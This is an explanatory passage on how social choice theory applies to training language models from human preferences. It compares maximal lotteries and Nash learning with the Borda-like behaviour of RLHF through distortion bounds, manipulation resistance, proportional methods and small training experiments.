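A maximal lottery gives each option a probability of being picked, chosen so that the player at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call this an equilibrium strategy. If there is a Condorcet winner, such as blue in the colours example, the lottery puts all its probability on it. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered such lotteries in 1965 and Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984. A maximal lottery always exists, and linear programming can find one efficiently.

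The lottery has to divide probability among several options when majorities form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks red > green > blue, another ranks green > blue > red, and a third ranks blue > red > green. Red then beats green, green beats blue, and blue beats red, each by 2 to 1. The only maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) argues that this respects the people's diversity, since picking any single colour would arbitrarily favour one of three equally large groups.

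If a three-way cycle has unequal margins, the lottery picks each option with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24, and C beats A by 10. The lottery picks A 60% of the time, B 25% and C 15%, whereas the Borda count elects B.

### What the lottery gains and loses

We saw earlier that a rule that treats a balanced cycle as a tie can't both merge groups consistently and always elect a Condorcet winner. Randomising avoids this conflict. In that example, the group of six whose majorities form a cycle has only one maximal lottery, which gives each colour a one-third chance, while the group of three chooses red for certain. The two groups have no lottery in common, so consistency doesn't restrict what all nine people choose together, and they can choose blue. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*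 proves that maximal lotteries are the only randomised rule that satisfies both a consistency condition of this kind and a condition on clones.

Adding exact clones therefore doesn't help anyone under this rule, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. For example, if people split evenly between red and blue, any mixture of the two is maximal, but a new shade of blue that 50.1% of people prefer to red and 50.1% prefer to the original blue gets all the probability.

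A losing option can also gain from a new rival. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two of three voters prefer one option to another. Adding a third option that beats the first and loses to the second creates a cycle of majorities, and the second option's probability of winning rises from 0 to one third. Strategic nomination is still possible, but it is harder than under the Borda count because the new option has to beat the current winner.

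Under the lottery, an option can even become less likely to win when it gains support. In Condorcet's example, suppose one voter who ranked A just below B now ranks it just above. A's margin over B grows from 6 to 8, which raises C's probability to 19%, and A's own probability falls from 60% to 57%. Under the Borda count, A would gain a point. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, list avoiding such drops as one condition that the Borda count meets and maximal lotteries fail.

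### How Nash learning trains towards the lottery

A language model can't solve the game by listing every possible answer, so Nash learning from human feedback fits a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. The language model then improves by playing against itself. It writes several answers, the preference model compares them, and training makes the winners more likely. The competing answers come from the current model or recent versions of it, so they change during training.

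As with RLHF, the training objective contains a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the preference model may be more accurate for answers like those the reference policy writes, and the developer may want to stay close to a model that is known to be safe. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes the equilibrium as a fixed point, which in the notation used so far is

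new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β · win rate of y against the new model)

This is the IPO formula, except that Nash learning uses an answer's win rate against the trained model's own answers instead of a fixed pool of rival answers.

The effect depends on how strongly the developer trains. These are the results for the colour example if the reference policy gives all three colours equally often:

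| | RLHF, β = 1 | RLHF, β = 10 | Nash, β = 1 | Nash, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 51% | 95% | 37% | 31% |
| Blue | 38% | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| Green | 11% | 0% | 27% | 5% |

With β = 1, Nash learning also puts red slightly ahead, because green still makes up 27% of the model's answers and red does better than blue against any pool that is more than 20% green. Blue overtakes red once β exceeds about 2.3, because green is then rare enough. So when training is weak, Nash learning behaves much like a Borda count against the reference policy, and the choice between the two methods matters mainly when training is strong.

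With β = 50, blue's share reaches about 99%. Red and green are then almost equally rare, even though everyone prefers red to green, because each is compared almost entirely with blue and wins 40% of those comparisons. Nash learning finds the best answer but may reveal little about how the others rank.

### How much average utility can a rule lose?

Neither rule uses utilities, so both can fail to choose the answer with the highest average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this possible loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule delivers, in the worst case. A rule with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

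They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1, and that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

P(a person prefers x to y) = σ(b · (utility of x − utility of y))

The number b measures how closely choices follow utility. With b = 5, a person chooses the best possible answer over the worst 99.3% of the time. If they value one answer 0.1 more than the other, they choose it 62% of the time.

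Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that b = 5 and a fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others. But against any other answer it wins about 99% of the minority's votes and 38% of the majority's, or almost exactly half overall. All the other pairs are evenly split too. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can identify the special answer, and with many answers a guess will almost always miss it. The special answer would have given people 2.5 times as much utility on average.

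Gölz and colleagues turn this into a general lower limit. When each person supplies one comparison and there are many answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

The limit is 2.53 for b = 5 and close to b/2 when b is large. If each person makes several comparisons, it still applies to any rule that seldom picks a Condorcet loser, including the Borda count and maximal lotteries.

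Maximal lotteries reach this limit exactly, and the proof is short. With b = 5, the logistic curve is never steep enough for a person's chance of preferring x to y to exceed

½ + 1.25 · (utility of x) − 0.49 · (utility of y)

This bound is linear, so it also holds for averages over the whole population. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against every answer, including the one with the highest average utility. Therefore 1.25 times the lottery's average utility is at least 0.49 times the best possible average, and the ratio of these two numbers is 2.53.

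The argument for the Borda count is less direct, since the Borda winner does well against the pool of answers but may lose to the best one. Gölz and colleagues had to use the bound twice, which gave a limit of 2.53², or about 6.4. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, improved this to

b · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

For b = 5, this limit is 5.07, exactly twice the unavoidable distortion of 2.53. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the Borda count's distortion is at least about b when b is large, so the new limit is nearly tight for large b. The Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, has the same upper limit as the Borda count.

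Rules that use only first places do much worse. These are the values for b = 5 and a very large number of voters:

| Rule | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 2.53 |
| Borda count | at most 5.07 |
| Copeland rule | at most 5.07 |
| Plurality with 100 alternatives | at least about 49 |
| Random dictatorship with 100 alternatives | at least about 100 |

The last row shows how severe the measure can be. Suppose everyone gets a tiny benefit from one answer and nothing from the other 99. First choices are almost random, so random dictatorship picks the useful answer only about 1% of the time. The ratio is close to 100, although nobody has lost much. With enough votes, the useful answer's small advantage in every comparison would make it the Borda winner.

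### Why better guarantees may not help the people who lose out

A distortion bound describes the worst-case population, and many real populations may be far from it. The maximal lottery also does no better than the Borda count in the two examples where the Borda count doesn't reflect strong preferences. In the college example, essay tips are the Condorcet winner, so the lottery always picks them, as the Borda count does. In the summary example, the medium summary beats each of the others by two to one, so the lottery always picks that compromise too.

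The guarantees for both rules also depend on noise, because noise lets votes show how strongly people prefer an answer. If everyone always chose the answer they preferred, this information would disappear. Gölz and colleagues note that the Borda count and every rule that always elects Condorcet winners would then have infinite distortion.

The size of b in practice therefore matters. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, b is about 4.6. The maximal lottery then guarantees about 43% of the best average utility, and the Borda count guarantees at least 21%. Few developers would be happy with either figure, which is a reason to collect better evidence of how much people care, whichever rule is used.

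### Why RLHF can do far worse near its reference policy

The bounds for the Borda count assume that the developer can choose any answer. In practice, the penalty for drifting from the original model may rule out the highest-scoring answer, leaving the model to choose among answers whose scores may be badly wrong.

Gölz and colleagues show how this can go wrong with three answers. Here is a version of their example with b = 5:

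| | Utility to 97% of people | Utility to 3% of people | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

Suppose that C appears in the training comparisons 200 times as often as A or B. Almost everything the reward model learns about A and B then comes from their comparisons with C. B does slightly better in those because its few supporters are enthusiastic, so B gets a higher score than A. This would be harmless if the model could answer C. But suppose the reference policy answers A or B about equally often and C almost never, and the developer lets the model drift from that policy far enough to settle on A or B but not far enough to make C common. RLHF then settles on B, which is worth about a sixth as much as A.

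In a direct comparison, 71% of people would choose A over B. Nash learning uses this preference because its opponent must stay close to the same reference policy, and so also chooses mainly between A and B. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's guarantee holds under any such limit, relative to the best model the limit allows.

RLHF's worst-case loss grows exponentially with b. With b = 10, the loss in a similar example can exceed a factor of 600. If the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently from the same distribution, the loss has no limit, even for a fixed b.

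These results rely on training comparisons between answers that are very different from the reference policy's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get in the usual setup, where the reference policy writes both answers in each pair. The results are more worrying for developers who reuse comparisons of other models' answers, as is common with public datasets.

### Does the penalty make the rules fairer?

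Social choice theorists usually study rules without a penalty, so their results may not carry over to training. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, proves that adding the penalty improves the fairness properties of the maximal lottery, which it calls the von Neumann winner, while the Borda count still fails important conditions. The paper concludes that developers should prefer methods based on the von Neumann winner.

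One likely benefit appears in Condorcet's example, where A lost probability by gaining a vote. A strong enough penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference policy, so A's opponents hardly change when A gains a vote. A's win rate and probability therefore both rise.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* reports further results by Korkmaz for the standard penalty, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, consistency when groups merge, a version of respect for unanimity, and approximate protection against lying. Other penalties don't always give the same guarantees.

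Independence can't mean the same thing here as in Arrow's theorem, though. With β = 1, Nash learning gives red 37% and blue 36% when green is an option. Without green, blue leads by about 52% to 48%. The penalty keeps green in the model's answers, and green then affects how red and blue rank against each other, as it does in the Borda count. A stronger penalty can make Nash learning respond more sensibly to extra votes, but it also moves the result closer to Borda's.

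### Answers in proportion to group size

The Borda count and the maximal lottery can both ignore large minorities. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, both rules choose it every time. Kim and colleagues want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best.

Random dictatorship does this exactly, but pairwise tallies give only an upper limit on how many people rank each answer first. Since 60% of people prefer blue to red, at most 40% can have red as their favourite. Kim and colleagues use each answer's lowest win rate against any rival as its limit, and choose each answer with probability proportional to that limit.

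For the colours, the limits are 40% for red, 60% for blue and 0% for green, because nobody prefers green to red. They add up to 100%, so the method gives red 40% and blue 60%, the same as random dictatorship. With more serious contenders, the limits add up to more than 100% and the result is less exact. Kim and colleagues prove that with m alternatives, no method based on pairwise tallies can guarantee every group more than 2/m of its fair share, which is one fifth when there are ten alternatives.

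The method also discourages burying. If all three of blue's supporters falsely rank green above red, green's limit rises from 0 to 40% while the other two limits stay the same, so blue's probability falls from 60% to 43%. In general, a group that makes up a share w of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by lying.

Always choosing a Condorcet winner conflicts with proportional results because it would leave red's supporters with nothing. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves gradually from proportional results to maximin, a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Developers would have to decide which questions suit a proportional answer. Proportionality seems reasonable for favourite colours or writing styles, but it has the same problem with harmful answers as random dictatorship.

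### What speaks for the Borda count

A reward model gives each answer one score, which stays the same while the language model trains. The developer can reuse that score to choose the best of several answers, filter training data or check for unusual behaviour. A preference model can only compare answers, so covering every pair among 16 answers takes 120 runs, while a reward model can score them all in 16. If the comparisons form cycles, the developer still has to combine them.

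Training against a fixed score is also simpler than training against an opponent that keeps changing. DPO is simpler still because it needs neither a reward model nor fresh answers. Other rules may be harder to train with. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents smooth training losses that approach the Copeland and Kemeny rules, and describes a trade-off between fairness guarantees and stable training. This makes sense because a majority flips when a vote crosses 50%, so a loss that follows majorities closely has to be very steep there and nearly flat everywhere else. Reducing the votes to majority labels, or using the rule by Ge and colleagues, avoids this difficulty but requires several labels per pair.

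The Borda count also normally picks one winner. A chatbot that gives the same advice each time is easier to test and explain than one that chooses at random, and a random choice between two treatments may be hard to defend to a patient. The maximal lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, so this objection depends on how often that happens. With three alternatives and completely random rankings, majorities form a cycle in only about 9% of large electorates. Dong and colleagues cite a result by Liu and colleagues that some majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but that can't be true of every population. A cycle among poor answers also doesn't make the lottery randomise if a better answer beats them all.

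The main argument for choosing red, that it is broadly acceptable, also supports using the Borda count. Critics usually object that the rule prefers bland answers to distinctive ones, but a maximal lottery can do that too, as the example of the summaries shows.

### What happens when researchers train both?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on the colour example. They drew 2,048 comparisons from simulated people and trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with a self-play method from the Nash learning family.

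| Simulated people | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | almost always red | almost always blue |
| The same people, without green | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | always one colour (green in this run) | about a third each |

The results match the theory closely and confirm that the two methods follow different rules. But the model had to answer only one question with one of three words, and the comparisons covered all the pairs evenly, so the experiment can't show which method produces a better chatbot.

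Kim and colleagues used 1,297 real people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens website. They sampled 100,000 comparisons, repeated the test 50 times, and measured how often people would prefer the recommended film to a random one. RLHF scored 77.8% and Nash learning 77.1%. This measure favours RLHF, because the Borda count maximises the win rate against random rivals. Nash learning still came close, which suggests that the choice of rule made little difference to how popular the recommendations were.

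The methods differed more in how easily a group could manipulate them. A film's supporters could lie to raise its probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. The proportional method, with a moderate setting, reduced this gain to less than 0.1 points. Its fully proportional form gave every film at least 49% of its supporters' share, while RLHF and Nash learning both left some groups with nothing. The tradeoff was a win rate of only 59.9%.

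Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and compared their method with DPO. The win rate is now measured against the original model, and the last column shows how much of its fair share the worst-served group received.

| Task | Method | Win rate | Worst-served group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ten colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0% |
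| | Proportional | 61.6% | 9% |
| Answers for different levels of expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 13% |
| | Proportional | 76.1% | 14% |
| Answers in different styles | DPO | 84.8% | 38% |
| | Proportional | 84.0% | 50% |

On the colour task, proportionality causes a large loss and still leaves the worst-served group with very little. On the other two tasks, the loss is less than a percentage point, and the gain is clear only for style. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences for those two tasks and also sorted the answers into groups, which added noise. The method takes about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

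The distortion bounds are about average utility, which none of these experiments measures. The maximal lottery's advantage in average utility, including its protection against exponential losses near the reference policy, is so far theoretical. Testing it would require comparisons from people who disagree and a separate measure of how much they value each answer.
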